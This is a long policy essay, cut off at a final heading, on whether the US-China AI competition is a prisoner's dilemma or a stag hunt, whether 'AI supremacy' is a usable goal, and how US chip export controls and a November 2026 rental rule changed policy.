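Two governments can end up racing even if both would prefer not to. Game theorists explain this using payoffs, which are numbers that rate how good each outcome is for each side. The payoffs below are invented, and America's comes first in each pair.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
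| America races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose each country's payoffs range from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If China holds back, America gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, America gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. America therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it, because even a government certain of its rival's restraint would do better by racing.

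Now suppose that racing alone carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster worth −6, such as losing control of a very capable AI. The value of racing alone falls from 4 to 2, because 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2. A disaster could also hurt the country that held back, so suppose its payoff falls to 0. Racing together would be dangerous too, so suppose the payoff for that falls to 1.

| | China holds back | China races |
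|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| America races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does better by holding back if the other holds back, scoring 3 instead of 2, but it still does better by racing if the other races, scoring 1 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, though either can catch a hare alone. Each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

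If America thinks China will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q to America and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is therefore better if q is more than one half. At 60 percent, holding back is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, while at 40 percent the values are 1.2 and 1.4. A few speeches about winning the race, or a credible inspection, could shift a government's estimate enough to change which choice looks better.

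*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for when the first kind of game turns into the second. Let W be how much better winning is than mutual restraint, and D how much worse a disaster is. The game changes once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). In the example, W is 1 and D is 9, so the threshold is 10 percent. If W and D were equal, it would be 50 percent.

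The post presents this rule as an answer to people who say that fear of China makes a pause impossible, but the rule leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race. That fear affects how much trust a pause needs. If holding back alone were worth −5 instead of 0, America would have to be about 86 percent sure that China would hold back before doing so itself.

Both governments also have to believe in the danger. A government that put the chance of disaster at 2 percent would race, because it would value racing alone at 3.8 and mutual restraint at only 3. If the other government knew this, its best reply would be to race too, however worried it was.

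### RAND's version of the dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a more formal model for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline strategy and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them then builds AGI and receives the first mover's payoff, while the other still gains something by adopting the technology later.

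The result depends on whether the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of hurrying. If it does, the countries are more likely to accelerate and can get stuck in a position that neither can leave on its own. If the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The study therefore describes when a prisoner's dilemma would arise, but doesn't show that the United States and China are in one.

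The model also leaves out some of the hardest choices. It assumes that somebody will build AGI, so holding back can only mean going more slowly. It also assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, although real governments may keep racing because they disagree about the risks. The later RAND model, in which both countries sabotage each other, had a broadly similar result. Conditions for cooperation could appear when the model included cumulative dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

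Graylin objects that real governments can watch each other and respond, rather than choosing once without seeing what the other does, so a country that cheats this year may face retaliation next year. That is a good argument for cooperating on chip sales or accident reporting, where there will always be another round. It is much weaker if one round could give the winner a decisive advantage, because the loser might never get the chance to respond.

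He also describes the present as a stag hunt in which America chases the stag (superintelligence) alone while China collects hares (the practical benefits of using AI widely). The comparison doesn't quite work, because a lone hunter can't catch the stag, while an American company might well build superintelligence without China's help.

### The argument against racing to AGI

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the same power that makes superintelligence seem worth racing for also makes the race dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states care above all about survival, then a rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. Haste also makes it more likely that humans lose control of the system. Even a successful American project would put enormous power in a few hands and could undermine democracy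 at home.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by changing the values in a payoff table. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma much like the one above. They lower the value of racing together to account for the dangers of haste, and the value of racing alone because they doubt the winner could really dominate. After these changes, racing is no longer always the better choice. They then raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the possible gains from cooperation, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

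They say, fairly, that only the order of the payoffs matters, but the last change assumes a lot. A sceptic who thinks neither side could check whether the other was secretly training a better model won't accept that restraint is worth 5. Large data centres are fairly easy to monitor today, but they may become easier to hide as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

Their account of how racing harms safety is stronger. If racing makes AI improve twice as fast, each generation of models is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it in their work. Much safety research also consists of testing models for dangerous behaviour, which is useful only if the developer can delay a model that fails. That is very hard to do in a race. Laws and international agreements also take time to make, and faster AI progress does not shorten that time.

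Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with the research, so slower AI development might also slow progress on safety. This benefit is real, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of the argument. But it is a reason to build the next model and then spend longer doing safety research with it, while a race gives developers an incentive to move on quickly.

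The best objection to their argument is that China may race even if America doesn't, in which case America would face most of the danger anyway and might also lose. They don't say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race. They argue that no government is certain to race, and that an American sprint would make a Chinese one more likely. China's public plans partly support this argument. Chinese companies are harder to account for, because they are likely to keep improving their models for commercial reasons, and an American pause would let them catch up even if Beijing had no interest in a race.

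### Safety rules as the price of speed

The idea that the US is racing China has already influenced US policy. President Trump cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety reporting when he returned to office, and according to Lawfare, the race with China is central to the administration's turn against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules.

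Abiri calls this reasoning the Regulation Sacrifice and argues that it holds only if dropping the rules produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more to national security than hasty development takes away.

As evidence against a lasting lead, he cites the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Arena benchmark, which shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Arena is a poor measure of difficult work, but the lag measured in months also suggests that rivals catch up quickly. They can learn from openly released models, which made up about two-thirds of new foundation models in 2023, and from researchers, who often change employers and take what they know with them.

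Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this idea concerns environmental regulation, so it may not apply to AI. But his conclusion can hold even if rules cause some delay. If testing and reporting slowed American developers by 2 percent, they would lose about a week of progress a year from a lead of roughly three months. Long licensing procedures could cause much longer delays, so it matters a great deal which rule a politician proposes to drop.

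His third point is the most open to challenge. He grants that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as secure infrastructure or a breakthrough in defence. Even a few months' lead gives people more time to repair software, so someone who favours speed can accept that leads are short and still want one. But a short lead helps only those who use it well, and a developer that has skipped its own tests may not know what its model can do to the networks it is meant to protect.

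China has made some of the same trade-offs. In its 2023 rules for generative AI, it dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing, partly to help the industry grow, but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Graylin describes China's AI industry as one of the most heavily regulated in the world. This regulation weakens the claim that China would never accept a delay, although rules about political content do little to stop a model from escaping human control.

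Talk of a race can also undercut people in China who want stricter safeguards. Transformer reports that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the month the White House published its Action Plan, one Chinese participant told a meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for anyone in China to argue for guardrails.

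## Testing AI supremacy as a strategic objective

The United States could try to become supreme in AI even if its competition with China isn't a race. People who reject that goal often don't distinguish between four objections. A goal is incoherent if no possible outcome would satisfy it. It is indeterminate if several different outcomes would satisfy it and its supporters haven't chosen among them. It is unattainable if the intended outcome is clear but the country has no way to reach it, and unwise if the country could reach it but would lose more than it gained.

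Asia Times complains that American strategy depends on AGI, which nobody can define or measure and which may never arrive in the form people imagine. These objections partly undercut each other, because nobody can show that AGI is out of reach without an agreed definition of it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues both that the contest isn't a race and that it isn't worth pursuing. A government could accept either claim without the other. It could, for example, believe that the race is real but that winning wouldn't justify the resources required.

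Each complaint calls for a different response. Officials can fix an indeterminate goal by choosing one meaning, and an unattainable goal by aiming lower. They should drop an unwise goal even if it is precisely defined.

AI supremacy is a positional goal, one defined by rank, so the United States can reach it only if China doesn't. That doesn't make it incoherent. Two candidates for the same Senate seat can't both win, but each knows what winning would be. China's opposition makes the goal harder and more expensive to pursue, which are reasons to call it unattainable or unwise.

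Some combinations of American aims are incoherent. The United States can't supply AI to every country and also deny it to China. Nor can it permanently win a contest that it expects to continue forever. But officials could remove either contradiction by giving up one of its two parts. AI supremacy is also indeterminate, and that problem is harder to fix.

### Six tests and their results

A government that wants to use a goal to guide its decisions should be able to answer six questions about it:

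- What condition would count as success?
- How would anyone know that the country had reached it?
- Can the country reach it, and hold it while a rival reacts?
- Does it serve security, prosperity or liberty?
- Does it conflict with other American aims?
- What would the United States do next, and when could it stop?

Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) contrasts the AI competition with the American efforts to build an atomic bomb before Hitler and put a man on the Moon, where everyone knew what success would look like. The Reagan Foundation's *The China End State Question* says that any end state in China policy should be achievable at reasonable cost and risk, on a timetable that officials can plan for, and with lasting support from the public and allies.

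| Test | Whole chain | Lasting lead in models | Wide use at home | Market share abroad | Military superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Unclear, because the links have no weights | Unclear until officials choose a margin, a test and a duration | Clear if officials set a target | Unclear: share of users, revenue or chips | Unclear until officials name a mission |
| Evidence | Poor, since "ability to manage" is hard to observe | Fair for public models, poor for secret ones | Fair, though surveys disagree | Fair once officials choose a unit | Limited, since exercises can't reproduce a war |
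| Reach and hold | Impossible to judge without weights | Doubtful, because China copies quickly | Likely, because China can't easily undo it | Plausible for chips, doubtful for models | Possible for one mission, doubtful for all |
| Ends served | Potentially all three | Security, if the country uses the time | Mainly prosperity | Prosperity and some leverage | Security, unless it threatens China's deterrent |
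| Conflicts | Many, between the links themselves | Chip sales, open weights, safety testing | Few | Chip controls | Stability in a crisis |
| Next step and stopping point | None | Slow China or speed up; stop at the chosen margin | Help users adopt AI; stop when more use doesn't pay | Sell more; no natural stopping point | Prepare for the mission; review as China adapts |

A lasting lead in frontier models would be the easiest form of AI supremacy to turn into a usable goal, because analysts already estimate China's lag in months. Officials would still have to decide how many months' lead to aim for. The main difficulty is keeping the lead, since the best public Chinese models are only about three months behind.

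Such a lead would also do less for liberty than its supporters hope. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed human enforcers and that powerful AI could remove that need. But it also describes Chinese security agencies already using facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang, and this surveillance didn't require the world's best model. An American lead would delay more advanced repression by the length of the lead. It might do more for people outside China if it stopped Beijing from coercing their governments.

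The White House has come closest to naming a measure of success when the goal is market share abroad. Sriram Krishnan, its senior policy adviser for AI, said that for winning, "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Like David Sacks, he wanted most of the world to use American technology. But which country leads can depend on whether share is measured by use or revenue. On OpenRouter, Chinese models were used more, while American models earned more.

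Military superiority is much easier to assess for a particular mission than across every military use of AI, because commanders can plan and rehearse a mission such as defeating an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait. Superiority might also leave Americans less safe if it endangered China's nuclear forces.

Wide use of AI at home is the strongest of these goals, partly because it doesn't have to be measured against China. The United States can help most of its clinics and small factories save time with AI whatever China does, but a policy meant to make Americans use AI more than the Chinese could save billions of hours and still fail. The other meanings of "supremacy" also make better goals when officials aim to accomplish a task instead of outranking China, but then the word adds very little.

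### Huntington, Jervis and the price of primacy

American scholars argued over a similar goal, primacy, just after the Cold War. In *International Primacy* (1993), Robert Jervis defined primacy as being much more powerful than any other state by crude measures such as economic output and the size of the armed forces. A state with primacy can influence more issues and more countries than any rival. Jervis asked whether the United States still needed to seek it.

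*American Primacy* (Walt, 2002) summarises his reasons for doubt. Nuclear weapons limit how far great powers can threaten each other, and shared rules, institutions and a habit of democratic compromise govern relations between them. Extra power is therefore less useful than it used to be. Samuel Huntington replied in *Why international primacy matters* (1993) that most people thought primacy obviously mattered but had forgotten why. He considered it central to American welfare and security and to "the future of freedom".

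Stephen Walt, a Harvard political scientist, mostly agreed with Huntington. He argued that primacy made the United States safer, richer and more influential, and that it reduced the danger of war between great powers, because nearly equal sides can each persuade themselves that they would win, while a country that is far ahead has no need to fight and the others don't dare. The United States he was describing had an economy more than twice the size of Japan's, then the second largest, and spent more on defence than the next nine countries combined.

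Walt's argument about war is a good argument for having an enormous lead in AI, but not for pursuing one from the present position. In models, the two countries are close to the near-equality that he thought most dangerous. If the United States tried to pull far ahead, it would have to pass through that dangerous stage while China watched and prepared. The crude measures of primacy also agreed in 2002, so people could recognise it without a careful definition. In AI they don't agree, because the United States has several times China's computing power but only a few months' lead in models.

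Jervis's point about democratic compromise doesn't apply to relations between Washington and Beijing, but nuclear weapons still limit what either could do with a military advantage. Even without nuclear weapons, military superiority might not pay for itself. Drezner (2013), in *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)*, concluded that policymakers had exaggerated its economic benefits. He found the best evidence for benefits that many countries share, and military predominance played only a supporting part in producing those. The economic case for AI supremacy therefore has to rest on how people use AI at work.

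The goal has also become more demanding since 1993. Huntington wanted the United States to keep a position it already held. *Neo-Primacy and the Pitfalls of US Strategy* (Shifrinson 2020) describes a newer school of thought whose supporters want to regain dominance by building up American strengths and, where necessary, undercutting Chinese gains. Calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance in AI fit this newer version. Holding a lead over countries that aren't trying to take it takes much less effort than weakening a determined rival, so Huntington's case for primacy doesn't automatically justify the effort required today.

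### Whether China policy needs an end state

An end state is the condition a strategy is meant to bring about. In *Defining Success*, a report from the think tank CSIS, Blanchette and McElwee (2024) asked more than 20 scholars whether US policy towards China needs one. Nearly all of them expected economic, technological and military friction to last at least until China's political direction changed.

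One contributor, the Johns Hopkins professor Hal Brands, argued that Washington needs a "theory of victory", an account of how competing now will eventually produce a better peace. If Americans don't know what they are trying to achieve, he argued, they can't tell whether they are making progress. By 1947 the diplomat George Kennan had such a theory for the Cold War. He thought that if the United States resisted Soviet expansion for long enough, the Soviet system would collapse or become less threatening.

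Brands saw two possible theories for China. In "competitive coexistence", the United States keeps its military and technological advantages until Chinese leaders decide that coercing their neighbours doesn't work. In "regime failure", the rivalry ends only when China's power declines or its system of government changes. He thought the evidence favoured regime failure, but warned that denying China technology to speed this up could make the rivalry more dangerous.

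Under either theory, superiority in AI is a means to something else. The United States would judge success by what Beijing did about Taiwan, for instance, and could relax once China's behaviour or power had changed. Brands admits that it would be hard to tell a real change of mind from a tactical pause. Even so, either theory gives AI policy a possible stopping point, which the goal of supremacy doesn't.

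*Concrete Goals and Strategic Bargaining with China* (Shirk, 2024), in the same CSIS collection, argues that specific goals would give Beijing a reason to behave more responsibly. A government can bargain over a specific demand, such as a limit on a type of cyberattack. If the United States demands supremacy, China has nothing to offer except to accept an inferior position.

Other officials and scholars prefer to manage the competition without deciding how it ends. Jake Sullivan and Kurt Campbell, both senior Biden officials, wanted "a steady state of clear-eyed coexistence" on terms that favoured the United States, according to The National Interest's *Why Trying to 'Defeat' the Chinese Communist Party Could Backfire*. *Reframing the Nature of Strategic Competition* explains that the US military's concept for competition similarly defines success as staying free to pursue national interests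 at acceptable risk and cost while avoiding armed conflict.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. A steady state can be as specific as an end state, and officials can check every year whether it still holds. Lee and Lee, for example, describe success as a lasting and favourable arrangement in East Asia that a strong China continues to challenge. The problem arises when officials promise endless competition without describing the state they want to preserve. Engelsberg Ideas' *Imagining the endgame of the US-China rivalry* warns that this could strengthen hardline nationalists on both sides and alienate countries caught between them. FPRI's *Charting the End State for US Strategy Toward China* (2025) adds that a strategy without a coherent goal risks becoming reactive and fragmented.

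### Can a direction be enough?

Supporters of AI supremacy can reply that good policies often have a direction but no endpoint. Police forces, for example, try to reduce crime without deciding how much would be acceptable. NSI's *Quick Concept* argues that ideas such as victory don't suit modern competition, in which any advantage is temporary and a country has to keep renewing it.

Sullivan now takes a similar view. *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan, 2026) argues that the contest with China has no end date and that beating China isn't the goal. In his view, the United States will have failed if it gets ahead on some measure but its people are no safer and have no more opportunity. This is a considerable change from his 2022 demand for the largest possible lead in chips. He now wants a strong industrial base, faster military innovation, American digital infrastructure abroad and a stable relationship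 with China.

A goal can guide strategy without an endpoint if people agree on what counts as progress and how much they would give up for more of it. Crime reduction usually meets the first condition. AI supremacy doesn't, as the decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China showed. Sullivan's list is more useful because it names purposes, but he wants all the advantages "at once" and doesn't rank them for officials who have to choose. In the Lowy Institute article, Dan Wang proposes that both countries try to "win the AI future" instead of the race. His proposal removes the endpoint but doesn't make the meaning of winning any clearer.

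The cost of extending the lead matters because each extra month may be worth less than the one before. In an invented example, suppose the first three months of lead are worth $30 billion a year to the United States, the next three $10 billion and the three after that $2 billion. Each three-month step costs $8 billion a year in lost sales and enforcement. The first two steps bring net gains of $22 billion and $2 billion, and the third brings a net loss of $6 billion. The government should therefore stop at six months, but an official told to make the lead as large as possible would keep going.

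### What voters and agencies agree on

Vagueness can also be an advantage, because agencies and voters who disagree about details can support the same goal. The public seems to support this goal. In the spring of 2025, before the White House published its Action Plan, RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead the world in developing and using AI. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37 percent rated its importance 10 out of 10, and 72 percent rated it at least 6. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38 percent answered 10 and 72 percent answered at least 6.

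RAND concluded that Americans see AI as a contest their country must win, which goes a little further than its two questions support. People can think leadership is very important without wanting dominance, and neither question included a trade-off. The answers also suggest two motives. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership mattered more, but they weren't noticeably more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that many of them care about the technology's opportunities, while fear of a Chinese lead reflects wider attitudes to China.

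Support weakens when people are asked about the means. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article, cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which three in four Americans said AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm, and most Americans also oppose new data centres near their homes. These views are compatible with RAND's survey, since a person can want the US to be first in AI and still object to a data centre nearby. But a president who relied on this general support could lose it once construction began.

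Agreement among officials can also keep a goal from being questioned. *Why Washington Doesn't Debate Grand Strategy* (Friedman and Logan, 2016) argues that because both parties supported primacy, politicians had little demand for criticism of it. Think tanks concentrated on how to carry it out, and mostly academics asked whether it was a good idea. Something similar may be happening in AI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A goal that can win support for any proposal doesn't help officials choose between proposals, though it may still help get a budget through Congress.

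### The danger of settling for less

The most serious defence of seeking AI supremacy is that China may take first place if the United States stops seeking it. Walt recounts that the State Department's planning staff reasoned similarly in 1947, writing that to seek less than "preponderant power" would be "to opt for defeat". *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the consulting firm American Global Strategies, makes a modern version of the argument. It argues that if Beijing exports its AI systems and its way of governing them, it could end up controlling networks and standards that other countries depend on, and that the United States has years, not decades, to prevent this.

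Claude Mythos Preview is also a recent example of why being first can matter. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had built a model like it before an American one did, the Chinese government would have had first use of its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

A country can decline to seek supremacy without accepting second place. The fear is that China could control or coerce other countries, and many conditions short of American supremacy would prevent that, including rough equality. The people who insist on first place also disagree about how to get it. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, while American Global Strategies thinks controls on general AI technology may no longer be useful and expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to have a significant presence in the Chinese market.

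The argument does give the United States good reason to aim for some lead as a margin of safety. Nobody knows exactly how far behind China is, and a small US deficit could become permanent if leads in AI reinforce themselves. A government that aims only for equality may therefore discover too late that it has fallen behind. But the size of the lead should depend on how wrong the estimates could be and how quickly the country could recover, so the argument gives only weak support for seeking an unlimited one.

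### A minimum lead

Instead of supremacy, the United States could aim for the minimum lead that a particular task requires. Suppose a new model can find dangerous flaws in widely used software. If American defenders need one month to find the flaws, one to write the fixes and four to install them in hospitals and power stations, they need a six-month lead. If the estimate of China's lag could be wrong by two months, the United States should aim for eight.

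The relevant lag here is the one in cybersecurity, rather than the three-month lag on general benchmarks. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months for open-weight models, which would cover the work but not the whole margin of error. The government could also reduce the lead it needs by cutting the installation time from four months to two, which would help as much as slowing China by two months, without provoking anyone.

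Anthropic proposes a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it calls enormously advantageous, and wants one in models, domestic adoption and worldwide distribution. The figure is specific, but the company doesn't derive it from a task that takes that long. Without such a task, nobody can say why 12 months would be enough or whether nine would be a failure.

### Denial, resilience and sufficiency

Denial means preventing China from dominating others without trying to dominate China. The Pentagon adopted this as its general goal in its January 2026 National Defense Strategy, which says the aim is "not to dominate China" but to stop anyone from being able to dominate the United States or its allies (Washington Times, 2026). CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* notes that American officials had given similar reassurances in private, but recent national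 strategies had not included them. The Pentagon's call for "Military AI Dominance" earlier that January makes the reassurance harder to believe.

Unlike supremacy, denial wouldn't require China to fail, because the United States and China could both be safe from domination. Officials would have to spell out what counts as domination, such as being able to shut down an ally's power grid or being its only supplier of AI chips. They could then check each item separately. Influence over another country's values or rules would be much harder to check.

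Resilience is the ability to keep functioning during an attack, a shortage or a rival's lead in AI. Frelinger and Mueller want countries to be able to withstand a rival's temporary lead. Sullivan is concerned with supply chains, and concedes that complete resilience is probably impossible, though each weakness a country fixes gives its opponent less leverage. Anthropic uses the word for political stability while AI changes the economy. Each kind of resilience can be tested without knowing how good China's secret models are. For example, a hospital can disconnect its AI supplier for a day and see what stops working.

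Sufficiency means having enough capability for a stated purpose, regardless of how the rival ranks. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, and argues for enough technological, economic and military capability to deter aggression and defend democracies. The amount needed will change as China improves. A network that was secure against the best models in April 2026 might not have been by December. Agencies have an incentive to say they never have enough, so someone other than the agency asking for money should review whether it does.

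| Test | Minimum lead | Denial of Chinese dominance | Resilience | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Clear once a task sets the number | Clear if officials list what China must be unable to do | Clear for a particular system and threat | Clear if officials name the tasks |
| Evidence | Estimated lag on the relevant test | Exercises and checks on foreign suppliers | Drills and simulated attacks | Trials of each task |
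| Reach and hold | Possible for short leads | More plausible than supremacy | Partly, never completely | Possible, but the standard rises |
| Ends served | Security, if the country uses the time | Security and liberty | Mainly security | Depends on the tasks |
| Conflicts | Chip sales and open weights | Some trade with China | Cost and some efficiency | Competition between tasks for money |
| Next step and stopping point | Stop widening the lead at the chosen number | Fix each item, then keep checking | Fix the worst weaknesses until the next fix costs too much | Stop when trials succeed; repeat them as China improves |

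Sufficiency is the best of these as an overall goal because it requires officials to state what the capability is for. A minimum lead, denial and resilience can each serve particular tasks within it. Resilience wouldn't by itself stop an invasion of Taiwan or raise productivity, and software fixes would still have to be installed however large the lead was.

None of the four would be safe if a small Chinese lead could quickly become decisive. A government worried about that should watch whether the gap between the two countries has started to widen on its own, and raise its minimum lead if so. The Pentagon could also keep some tasks secret, since publishing exactly when American defences are only just sufficient would help anyone planning to overwhelm them.

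## How each definition would change US policy

Since 2022, US officials have tightened, loosened and again tightened the rules on selling AI chips to China, each time claiming the change would help keep America ahead. Either tighter or looser rules can make sense, depending on what the United States wants to be ahead in.

### How the controls work

A company that wants to export a controlled chip needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Officials nearly always refuse applications under a "presumption of denial", but weigh each one on its merits under "case-by-case review". BIS can therefore open a market by changing the review policy, without removing the chip from the control list.

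BIS can also target particular buyers and goods made outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to any company on its Entity List. Another rule extends US controls to some foreign goods made with American technology or equipment, including chips from Taiwan. The Entity List is easier to get round because it covers only the companies it names. In 2020 Huawei, then on the list, sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government. BIS didn't list Honor, so Honor could work with American companies again.

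### From October 2022 to the H200

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and the machines that make them (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Washington's strategy had several layers, blocking first the chips, then the software and machinery China would need to make its own, and finally the components it would need to build that machinery.

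Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which fell just below the limits because it had cut the speed at which the chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek used H800s for its AI model. In 2023 BIS closed this loophole by limiting "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia then designed the H20, which did less computation but had fast memory and ran finished models well.

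In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely, most other countries faced limits on total computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption that export licenses would be denied. The rule also controlled exports of advanced closed models' weights. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

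The new administration restricted the H20, then approved its sale in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much more capable H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by moving the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The seller has to show that exports won't delay American orders, and can ship to China no more than half as many chips as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely.

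The change applied only to chips going to China itself. Alibaba could apply for H200s to use in Hangzhou, but officials would normally refuse the same chips for an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia. The H200s also had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25 percent tariff. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, which may be why the chips had to enter the country first and be taxed as imports.

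Washington later approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and Nvidia's sales of H200s and related chips to China reached $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October.

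The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026)). Trump never approved sales of Blackwell, the generation in between, but he suggested in November that he might allow them in two or three years, once Blackwell was no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)). Selling China older chips while withholding the newest is close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

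### What changed in November 2026

In October 2023, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not make clear whether this covered rented computing. That gap let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

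On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, BIS released a rule aimed at this business. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- The worldwide licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies also covers companies from other countries under US arms embargoes, and it applies once a data centre gives them access to more than 12 million TPP.
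- Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the customer is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports.
- Chip factories have to check more carefully who designed the chips they make and who owns the designer.
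- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone, along with its control on model weights.

The 12 million TPP threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS exempted computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule had already made the rentals illegal, which surprised companies that thought renting chips was a lawful alternative to buying them.

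The new rule did not change the H200 policy. Nvidia itself stopped selling H200s to China, announcing on 17 November that it was no longer shipping the chips but giving no reason.

The administration was divided over the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wanted stronger controls, while the Commerce Department resisted, according to Indian Defense News' *US Tightens AI Chip Export Curbs Ahead of Trump's China Visit* (2026). Trump described the dispute between Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as being about how friendly to be with China, and didn't mention what kind of lead the country needed.

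### Smuggling and enforcement

Renting gives China far more computing power than smuggling does. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas rentals and another 7 percent from smuggled chips (The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026)). If the United States stopped both and nothing replaced them, China would have about 60 percent of the forecast amount. If its capacity grew at the recent world rate of 3.3-fold a year, China would make up the difference in about five months. That is an upper estimate, because no enforcement is perfect.

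The rules depend heavily on what a seller knows. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing the company's chips had reached China illegally. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer" and denied that Nvidia had broken the law (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Even if he is right, the system has a weakness, because a company can sell to a legitimate buyer and have little idea where the chips end up.

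Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips. Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025 after it blocked some inspections of shipments. Huang said he learned of this only later and had not told Nvidia's board about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is still investigating. After questioning Huang and the general counsel, one House committee chairman said Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a video-game chip company (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

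Nvidia has promised a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* (2026). Software that locates a chip could expose smuggling, but it wouldn't by itself show who was renting the chip. For rentals, BIS expects suppliers to record how a data centre checks its customers, and to treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. The Senate committee wants to question Lutnick on 17 December. Congress is also considering two bipartisan bills that would add controls, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act.

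### One sale under each definition

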